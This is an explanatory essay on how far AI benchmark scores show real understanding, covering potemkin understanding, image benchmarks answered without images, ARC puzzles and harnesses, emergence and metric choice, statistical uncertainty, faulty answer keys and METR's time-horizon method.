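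A new model's success on MNLI doesn't show how BERT scored 84% on it in 2019. BERT was following the word-overlap rule, and the retrained version got the same score without it. A higher score alone doesn't show that the new model works differently either, because a system can also improve by finding more shortcuts or combining them better, as BERT did with the cue words in the argument task. If the new model also does well on the HANS cases where the rule fails, that is good evidence that it isn't using the rule. It could still be using another shortcut that nobody has tested for, or it could have seen the HANS sentences in training, as they have been public since 2019.

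## Can exams, image questions and puzzles show understanding in a model?

GLUE and SuperGLUE were built for machines, but developers now also test models on exams written for people, including college entrance tests and medical exams. Schools and employers have long trusted such exams, but their trust comes from experience with human candidates. It may not justify treating a model's high exam score as more convincing than a high score on GLUE. Image questions and abstract puzzles raise a similar problem, because a model may reach the right answer in a way the test's designers never considered.

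### Exams and the mistakes people make

A few questions are usually enough to find out whether a student knows what a haiku is. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that this works because human misunderstandings are few and follow patterns. For example, a student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a well-chosen question will expose it.

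They put the argument in symbols. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as definitions of a haiku and poems that may or may not be haikus. An interpretation is a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$ that gives 1 to the strings somebody accepts as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people can hold. A keystone set $S \subseteq \mathcal{X}$ is a minimal set of strings such that

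$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

In other words, a person who gets everything in $S$ right must understand the concept. An exam that contains a keystone set is therefore a good test for people, however short it is.

The definition covers only interpretations in $\mathcal{F}_h$. Let $\mathcal{F}_l$ be the set of interpretations that language models can have. If an interpretation in $\mathcal{F}_l$ is wrong but agrees with $f^*$ on every string in $S$, a model with that interpretation passes the exam without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages that were supposedly only façades, and call each string the model gets wrong a potemkin.

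Testing the model on fresh exam questions doesn't remove the problem. A model that gets 95% on one random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another. But people care about exam results because they expect them to predict success at other things, and that prediction is reliable for a model only if it has no potemkins.

To look for potemkins, the researchers used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychological biases. The models then had to use each concept by judging whether an example fitted it, generating an example under set constraints, and editing an example so that it did or did not fit.

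The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they often failed to use the concept:

| Task | Reported failure rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Generating examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate, for classification errors, looks the worst only because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled it. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions wrong, so after doubling, a rate of 1 matches guessing. They did not rescale the other two rates.

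In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then correctly judged that its own words didn't rhyme. A model might fail like this because it has a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, or because it has no settled idea of it. To find out, the researchers asked models to produce an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then asked in a separate query which it was. Without the doubling, GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so only 1.5% of the time. But consistency did not guarantee correct use. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, contradicted itself less often than the related DeepSeek-V3 but failed more of the editing tasks.

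A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human baseline. The missing baseline is a serious gap because the whole framework depends on a claim about people, which Mancoridis and colleagues support with examples of failures that, in their judgement, nobody who understood the concept would make. The post also wrongly halves all the failure rates. The researchers had doubled only the classification rate, so the post's figure of 20% for generating and editing is too low. Even with its lower figures, the post accepts that people who could define a concept would probably fail less often than the models did.

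Another reason for caution is that few exams ask only for definitions. Students in a game theory exam have to analyse games they haven't seen before, which is close to what the models failed to do here. The results are therefore stronger evidence against trusting a fluent explanation than against exams in general. Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter keystone set that required several correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions, so a slightly longer exam would not have solved the problem.

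All seven models are old, but newer ones also state rules they then fail to use. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 failed two of five trials because it dropped or distorted a rule it had already stated correctly about an unfamiliar world. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to fail at other stages. With only five trials per model, these results are closer to case studies than to estimates of failure rates.

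*KLEAR* (2026) separates knowledge from its use more carefully. Its Korean questions come in sets that require the same knowledge but progressively more skill in applying it. None of the eight models did better at the most demanding level than at the one below. When the researchers supplied the knowledge, accuracy at the most demanding level still ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%, so some errors came from how the models applied it.

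The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares questions about what a character in a story knows or believes with questions that require using that information, for example to predict what the character will do. On one set of stories, models did 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points worse on the applied questions. On another set, the gap was between −0.8 and 8.5 points. A model's ability to apply what it can state evidently varies too much between tests for any one benchmark to measure it.

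### Image questions without the images

Niven and Kao showed that BERT could do well on an argument test without seeing the arguments. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on six benchmarks, three of them medical, that ask questions about pictures and videos. They tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the images, then submitted the same questions without the images and didn't mention that anything was missing.

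The models could usually answer without the images. On six image benchmarks, they kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were removed. On a separate set of 200 questions about pictures that didn't exist, the models tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Asadi and colleagues call such an imagined picture a mirage.

That percentage is easy to misread because guessing raises it. It is the score without images divided by the score with them. With four options per question, guessing gets 25% right, so a model that scores 60% with images and guesses without them would keep 25/60, or 42%, of its accuracy. On VQA-RAD, a set of 430 yes-or-no questions about medical scans, guessing gets 50% right, so a model that scores 80% with the scans would keep 62.5%.

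A fairer comparison subtracts the score expected from guessing, $c$, from both figures. If $A_0$ is accuracy without images and $A_1$ is accuracy with them, the share of above-chance accuracy that remains is

$$\frac{A_0 - c}{A_1 - c}.$$

Asadi and colleagues give the counts needed to calculate it for three of the benchmarks. MicroVQA has questions about microscope images, and MedXpertQA-MM has expert medical questions, both with five options per question. MMMU-Pro covers 30 academic subjects, with four options per question.

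| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Plain ratio | Ratio above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

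The correction makes the finding smaller, but both models still do much better than guessing, and GPT-5.1 keeps about half of its above-chance accuracy. The counts also conflict with one of the paper's headline claims, that on every benchmark, every model scored more points without images than it gained from seeing them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. The figures behind the claim may come from a different run.

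A model can guess the answer to a question from the patient's history, from implausible wrong options, or from how common a condition is. It may also have seen the question in training. Asadi and colleagues can't say how much each of these contributes, but they found that just naming the data set in the prompt raised accuracy significantly, which suggests the models had learned something about particular benchmarks.

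To find questions that don't need the image, test designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. This check misses some of them. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when told to guess than when it answered as if the image were there. MMMU-Pro's makers had filtered out questions that text-only models could answer, but GPT-5.1 still got nearly half of the remaining ones right without images.

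ReXVQA is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the benchmark's public training set of more than 570,000 questions, with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test set, the model beat every leading model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

A model that cannot process images scored high on this benchmark, so a high score is not by itself evidence that a model has read the X-rays. The comparison with radiologists shows less, because the model had trained on hundreds of thousands of questions from the same source as the test, and presumably no radiologist had. From that training it had learned which answers were likely to be marked correct.

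None of this shows that models ignore images when they have them. A doctor who can guess a diagnosis from a patient's age and symptoms may still look at the scan and change her mind. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images, and their data contain good evidence that models do. They removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered correctly without its image, which left 428 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions. With the images, the three models got between 67.1% and 72.8% of those right, which they could hardly have done without using the images.

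On MicroVQA, the same procedure left 240 questions. The models scored between 15.4% and 23.2% on them, and guessing would give about 20%. The models may have got little from the microscope images, but the low scores are hard to interpret because the filter also tends to keep the hardest questions and those whose wording suggests a wrong answer.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked inside two open models for signs that they were answering without using the images they had been given. They labelled a response suspect if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and sound if the model had objected when the image was missing. They then trained simple classifiers to distinguish the two kinds of response using the model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. Given a matched pair of responses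 to VQA-RAD questions, their best classifiers identified the suspect one at least 96% of the time in both models.

So the two kinds of response differ internally, even with an image present. But the labels are only a proxy for ignoring the image, as Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge. A model that examines a scan and finds exactly what the question led it to expect would also give the same answer both times. The researchers suggest that some suspect answers come from the question's wording alone and others from a false internal picture, but they leave the causal test to future work.

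Training can correct some of this. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look*, gave a model part of an image and asked it to mark where that part lay in the whole. At first, its answers were unrelated to the part it received. After training on such examples, its boxes overlapped the correct region by 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 after ordinary training. The trained model also produced fewer false reports of seeing objects when it had no image.

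### ARC and the rules behind the answers

François Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test "a humanlike form of general fluid intelligence". Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills from limited experience, so a test of it should depend as little as possible on what the system already knows. Each ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. The rules draw on ideas that Chollet considers close to innate in people, such as objects, small numbers and basic geometry.

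Early language models did badly at such puzzles. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) cites an accuracy of 25% for GPT-4 and 91% for people on ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles organised around concepts such as "inside and outside". Then a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on ARC itself, and people began to ask whether it had solved the puzzles the way Chollet intended.

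Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to produce the grid for each ConceptARC puzzle and state the rule behind it. When the puzzles were presented as text, with a number for each colour, o3 produced the right grid up to 77% of the time, compared with 73% for people. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that were wrong.

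In one puzzle the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to take the colours that appear least often and return the one with the second-smallest code number. This rule fit all the examples and happened to give the right answer, but it ignored where the colours were. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

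The comparison with people is imperfect. People worked from pictures, so they had no code numbers to put in order, and for about 19% of their correct answers they gave no rule or one too unclear to classify. The models' stated rules may not describe how they solved the puzzles, but they are reasonable evidence of it, since Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the stated rule in more than 90% of the cases they examined.

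A model that uses an unintended rule hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because a few examples always fit many rules, just as the emeralds seen so far fit both "green" and "grue". People choose "the middle colour" because they find it simpler, and ARC's designers rely on that shared preference. The unintended rule becomes a practical problem when somebody expects the model to solve another puzzle about middles.

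A person who has grasped a rule can also do more with it than complete one grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, adapted the potemkin test to ARC by asking models to use each rule in five ways:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it
- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

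On 400 public ARC tasks, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 got 84–89% of the ordinary output grids right. These three models and two others each managed all five uses on only 21–58% of those tasks, and on 1–8% of 50 new tasks.

Part of the drop comes from requiring success on all five uses. A model that succeeded on each use 90% of the time, independently, would succeed on all five only $0.9^5$, or 59%, of the time. The researchers therefore retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had previously succeeded on all five uses. Testing all five uses once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while testing a single use five times did so in 20.2%. Varying the use exposed more failures, but on these tasks repetition alone would have exposed most of them, because GPT-5.4 was unreliable even when the form of the question stayed the same.

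Beger and colleagues also report that models contradicted their own rules. When a model had written a correct program but failed at another use, its wrong answer agreed with the program only 21.1% of the time. A low figure was almost inevitable, since a correct program and a wrong answer can agree only if the program has a fault that the examples didn't reveal. The figure does rule out the explanation that the models were applying a slightly different rule throughout. But each use began in a new context, generally with low reasoning effort, so the model had to work out the rule again and may have reached a different one. There are also no human results for the five uses, and many people who can complete a grid could not write the program.

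Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested reliability more directly by generating 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model they tested, the openly available Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but no model got all ten right on as many as 24% of the puzzles. The highest rate was still far above the roughly 1% expected if each grid had an independent 63.5% chance of being right. The models apparently applied some rules dependably and others hardly at all.

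The researchers also examined how the models represented the puzzles internally. Puzzles that required similar operations, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, clustered together even when their rules and scenes were very different. They did not cluster mainly by ConceptARC's categories, such as "inside and outside", so the models had formed abstractions, but mostly different ones from those the designers used to organise the benchmark.

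### The latest ARC-AGI scores

The original ARC is now called ARC-AGI-1, and leading models have nearly saturated it. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on it and 90.4% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In the annual ARC Prize competition, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

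Whether these scores exceed human ability depends on which people they are compared with. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, while Beger and colleagues cite an average of 64% for a larger group on somewhat easier public tasks. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers checked that at least two untrained people had solved each task, but this doesn't mean a typical person could solve them all.

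ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small interactive games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the scoring, which compares the number of actions a model takes on a level, $a$, with the number $h$ taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players:

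$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

A model that finishes a level in 100 actions when the person needed 10 scores 1% on that level. At launch, every leading model scored below 1% overall. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

The same model also scored 99.9%, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The scores differ because the model was run with different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it can carry over from one step to the next. The lower score comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, in which a model keeps only the notes it writes, and the higher one from OpenAI's own harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now also accepts a "provider adapter", which preserves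 the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with such an adapter.

### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what somebody does on a particular test, from competence, the underlying ability the test is meant to reveal. The text-only model's result on ReXVQA is a case of performance without competence, since the model could not read X-rays at all. The harness results are a good example of the opposite, where a model has an ability that the test does not show.

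In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI retested the same model with two features of its ordinary programming interface, one that kept the reasoning and one that summarised older material, and it scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. A person who had to forget their reasoning after each move would probably also play badly, but that wouldn't show that they couldn't reason.

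But a harness can also do the reasoning for the model. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-built harness and scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. Most of the competence behind the high score came from the people who built the harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a "Human Intelligence Harness" that scored 95.3% on the public games, and its makers put as much human intelligence into it as they could. Chollet would exclude harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He would allow general features that any user can switch on, provided testers report the settings and the cost.

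This seems the right place to draw the line if the question is what a model can do in ordinary use, but it doesn't show how general the ability is. The Decoder also describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a conventional puzzle before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

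A model can also fail because of the form in which it receives a problem. When Beger and colleagues gave o3 the ConceptARC puzzles as pictures, it produced the right grid for only 29.2% of them, even with programming tools, but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 5.8% of the grids and 23.5% of the rules right. The models often misjudged the size of a grid, which is a problem of vision rather than abstraction. Grid accuracy therefore understated how well the models grasped the intended abstractions in pictures, whereas it had overstated this in text.

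A low score is therefore as hard to interpret as a high one. Before concluding that the model lacks understanding, a researcher can change the format, supply whatever the test withheld, or ask the model for the rule separately from the answer. If the model then does better, the test was at least partly responsible for the original failure.

It is less clear whether models should have to make the same kinds of mistakes as people. Mancoridis and colleagues show that human exams are valid for models if $\mathcal{F}_l = \mathcal{F}_h$, meaning that models can misunderstand a concept in exactly the ways people can. This condition is stronger than necessary. An exam works for models as long as every wrong interpretation a model might have leads to at least one wrong answer on it, even if those interpretations are entirely unlike human ones.

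Human-like reasoning isn't always desirable either. Beger and colleagues give the example of finding patterns in protein sequences, where researchers may want a method that no person would think of. They consider shared abstractions more important when people have to work with a model, follow its explanations or rely on it in new situations. A model that makes familiar mistakes is easier to supervise than one that makes fewer but stranger ones.

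Teachers know from experience how students misunderstand fractions or haikus, and they write questions to catch those mistakes. Such questions are harder to write for language models because nobody has a comparable list of their mistakes, and one compiled for GPT-4o might not apply to GPT-6 Astra.

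## How scoring and averaging change what a number says

The same answers from a model can produce different scores, depending on how researchers turn them into a number. Researchers must decide whether a nearly correct answer earns partial credit, which questions the result is meant to cover, what to do about faulty questions or a model that broke the rules, and how to combine results if there are several tests. Any of these decisions can change how capable a model appears or where it ranks.

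### All-or-nothing scoring

Exact match, the metric GSM8K uses, gives no credit for a solution that goes wrong only at the last step. Suppose a problem takes 10 steps, a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. If mistakes are independent, the model's expected score is $p^{10}$.

| Steps right | Expected exact match on 10-step problems |
|---|---|
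| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

On a ten-step task where every step must be correct, a model that improves from 90% to 99% accuracy per step raises its exact-match score from 35% to 90%. An earlier improvement from 50% to 80% per step is more than three times as large in percentage points, but it raises the score by less than 11 points. Real models sometimes correct their own mistakes, so their scores need not match these calculations exactly.

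This arithmetic matters for a dispute about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Nobody can predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models, so a developer might not know what the next model can do before building it.

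In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed that abilities often seem to emerge suddenly because of the metric used. They scored fixed sets of model outputs in more than one way. On addition problems, Quanta Magazine reported, larger models got more of the digits right, so the ability to add appeared to grow gradually, while exact match on the same outputs had shown a jump. The researchers also examined the emergent abilities others had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of these appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives credit only if the model's top choice is correct.

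A small test set makes the jump look sharper. A model with an expected score of 0.1% will most likely get nothing right on a test of 100 items, so it seems unable to do the task at all. When Schaeffer and colleagues used more items, the small models scored above zero.

Any pass mark can have this effect, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows with a simple formula. Suppose a model's underlying skill rises smoothly with its size $s$, as $z_s = a \log s + b$, and the benchmark records a pass only when $z_s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The recorded result stays at 0 until the model reaches a certain size, then jumps to 1.

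The main reply is that some turning points remain when researchers stop using pass marks. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examines partly trained models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and on C-Eval, a similar set in Chinese. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is all-or-nothing, so the researchers added two continuous metrics. One was the probability the model gave to the correct option. The other was the Brier score. For a single question it is

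$$\sum_{k} (q_k - o_k)^2,$$

where $q_k$ is the probability the model gives to option $k$, and $o_k$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The score for a benchmark is the average over its questions, and lower is better. With four options, a model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75, and one that is certain of the right answer every time scores 0.

All three metrics began to improve markedly at about the same point in training, when the model's average error in predicting text had fallen below a threshold. This is good evidence that accuracy scoring did not create the turning point on these two benchmarks. But the curves only bend upwards there, which is a less dramatic finding than an ability appearing all at once.

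*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes during training in several continuous statistics, including word length and vocabulary. These statistics describe the text a model produces rather than its skill at any task, so they show that training can change a model abruptly, but not that any particular jump on a benchmark reflects such a change. Others dispute whether emergent abilities are new at all. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses work that attributes them to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and the model's use of examples in the prompt.

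Averaging can also hide a jump in ability. Developers start training from random numbers, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that training runs that differ only in those numbers can end up in two separate groups. If each run either acquires an ability or doesn't, and the share that acquires it rises slowly with model size, the average score will also rise slowly, even though no single model improved gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all of them. It also concludes that researchers still can't tell which changes in behaviour reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

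Exact match is still a useful metric. A bank transfer with nine of the ten digits in the account number right goes to the wrong account, so a bank should care about $p^{10}$. Somebody forecasting what next year's models will do should also look at $p$, because it changes long before the exact-match score does. Forecasting is still hard. Critics told Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer and colleagues did not explain how to predict when a given metric will jump.

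### The questions on the test and questions like them

GPQA-Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. If a model gets 90% of them right, the standard error by the formula used earlier for GSM8K is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{198}} \approx 0.021,$$

or about 2.1 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 4.2 points either way, from roughly 86% to 94%. On GSM8K's 1,319 problems, the same score had an interval of only 1.6 points either way.

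Whether this interval is the right one depends on what the 90% is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the whole population of similar questions. People often report one percentage without saying which they mean, and many benchmark papers give no uncertainty for either.

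The two have different errors because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Let $p_i$ be the probability that it gets question $i$ right. Write $V_b$ for the variance of $p_i$ between questions and $V_w$ for the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which reflects the model's inconsistency on a single question. If researchers run $n$ questions $K$ times each, the squared standard errors are

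$$\text{benchmark: } \frac{V_w}{nK}, \qquad \text{generalized: } \frac{V_b}{n} + \frac{V_w}{nK}.$$

If a model always gets the same 178 of the 198 questions right and always fails the other 20, one run measures its benchmark accuracy exactly. The estimate of its generalized accuracy still has a standard error of 2.1 points, and more runs won't reduce it, because the uncertainty comes from which questions the test happens to contain. If a model instead has a 90% chance of getting each question right, ten runs cut the standard error from 2.1 points to about 0.7 for both accuracies.

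Real models are somewhere between these extremes. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, compares two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. In "Penguins in a Table", models answer questions about simple tables, and in "Formal Fallacies", they judge whether arguments are valid. The models were more consistent across repeated runs of the same question on the table task than on "Formal Fallacies", but their results varied more from question to question. More runs would therefore improve precision more on "Formal Fallacies", while more questions would improve it more on the table task.

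The distinction can also affect whether one model counts as better than another. Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks, and NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Then the evidence supports the claim that one model did better on the questions tested, but not that it would do better on others of the same kind.

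A comparison also depends on whether the models miss the same questions. Suppose model A gets 178 of the 198 right and model B gets 184, a lead of 3.0 points. If B answered correctly every question that A did, plus six more, the 95% interval for its lead is about plus or minus 2.4 points, which excludes zero. If the two missed entirely different questions, the interval is about plus or minus 5.8 points, and B's lead could easily be luck. The published scores are 90% and 93% in both cases, so a reader can't tell which applies without the results for each question.

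Keller and colleagues recommend a method from other fields, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it gives each model an ability $a_j$ and each question a difficulty $d_i$, and assumes that

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j - d_i,$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that model $j$ gets question $i$ right. Because all the models' answers help estimate each question's difficulty, the method often gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging does. The price is a set of extra assumptions, some of which researchers can check against the data.

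GPQA-Diamond, like GLUE, is not a random draw from any list, but all these intervals for generalized accuracy assume that its 198 questions are a random sample of similar questions. No formula can correct for how the questions were chosen, so the interval is best read as the minimum uncertainty. The intervals also assume that the answer key is right.

### Wrong answer keys

MMLU's test set has 14,042 multiple-choice questions. At a score of 90%, the sampling error is about half a point either way, which is a much smaller problem than the errors in the answer key.

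Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had people check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each of the 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error. Some questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, while others have no right option, more than one, or wording too unclear to answer. In virology, 57% of the questions checked had an error.

If 6.49% of the questions are faulty, a model that makes no mistakes can be sure of credit on only about 93.5% of the test. It will probably score somewhat higher, because the key can still have the right answer to an unclear question. But to reach 100%, a model would have to match the key even where the key is wrong, and it would then outscore a model that answered every question correctly. As with GSM8K's faulty items, the distortion is greatest near the top of the scale, where a difference between 94%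 and 96% may reflect which model better predicts the key's mistakes.

Making a test longer reduces sampling error but not the error rate in its answer key. Averaging also hides where the errors are. Virology contributes little to the overall MMLU score, so a faulty virology section hardly affects it. But most of the questions in that section may be faulty, which matters to anyone who uses it alone to judge a model's knowledge of viruses.

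Checking thousands of answer keys by hand is slow, but the difficulty estimates from the NIST method can help reviewers decide which questions to check first. If strong models keep failing a question that seems easy, the key may be wrong, or the question may be harder than it looks. The estimates can't show which. For GPQA-Diamond, NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty the question writers had assigned and how hard the questions were for the 22 models. People and models may find different things hard, or the writers may have misjudged how hard their questions were for people.

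Coding benchmarks use automated tests instead of an answer key, and auditors of one of them, SWE-bench, have found faults in those tests too.

### How METR computes a time horizon

A percentage score is hard to interpret without knowing the questions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tries to avoid this problem by expressing ability in hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The model itself usually takes much less time, and the horizon doesn't measure how long it can work without supervision.

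METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The current version of the suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, up from 170 (METR, 2026). To find out how long a task takes, METR usually pays skilled professionals to do it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or a time from quality checks.

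Each model attempts each task several times and either passes or fails. METR (2026) sets out the next step in a March post on its modelling assumptions. It fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length $t$, which one can write as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

The fit gives two numbers for each model, the 50% time horizon $h$ and $\beta$, which measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 8 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the predicted chance of success is 89% on a one-hour task, 50% on an eight-hour task and 20% on a 32-hour task. The 80% horizon is 2 hours. With the same $h$ and a $\beta$ of 2, the 80% horizon would be 4 hours, so two models with the same 50% horizon can differ a good deal in reliability.

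METR groups similar tasks into families and gives each task in a family of size $k$ a weight of $1/\sqrt{k}$, so four similar tasks together count as two. To calculate a confidence interval, it repeats the fit many times on resampled families, tasks and attempts.

A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average across tasks. GPT-5's 50% time horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user whose two-hour job fails therefore can't assume that trying again will eventually work.

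The estimates become much less certain when a model can complete most of the tasks in the suite. In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, twice the figure for GPT-5.2 two months earlier, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR can only set an upper bound on the estimate if there are some tasks the model can't do, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest. The apparent acceleration that winter might therefore have been noise.

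The form of the fitted curve also affects the score. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. A steep curve would make failures on very easy tasks almost impossible, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, which extends it further into the long tasks. Without those failures, the curve could fall more steeply. This makes the metric unreliable at the long end of its range, and METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

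Other choices have effects of a similar size. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, although METR thinks the high scores on those tasks were probably legitimate. The human times are also noisy, and METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. In a January post, METR (2026) adds that different conventions for timing people could change the results by a factor of more than 1.25. Most of these alternatives give results within the published intervals, largely because the intervals are so wide.

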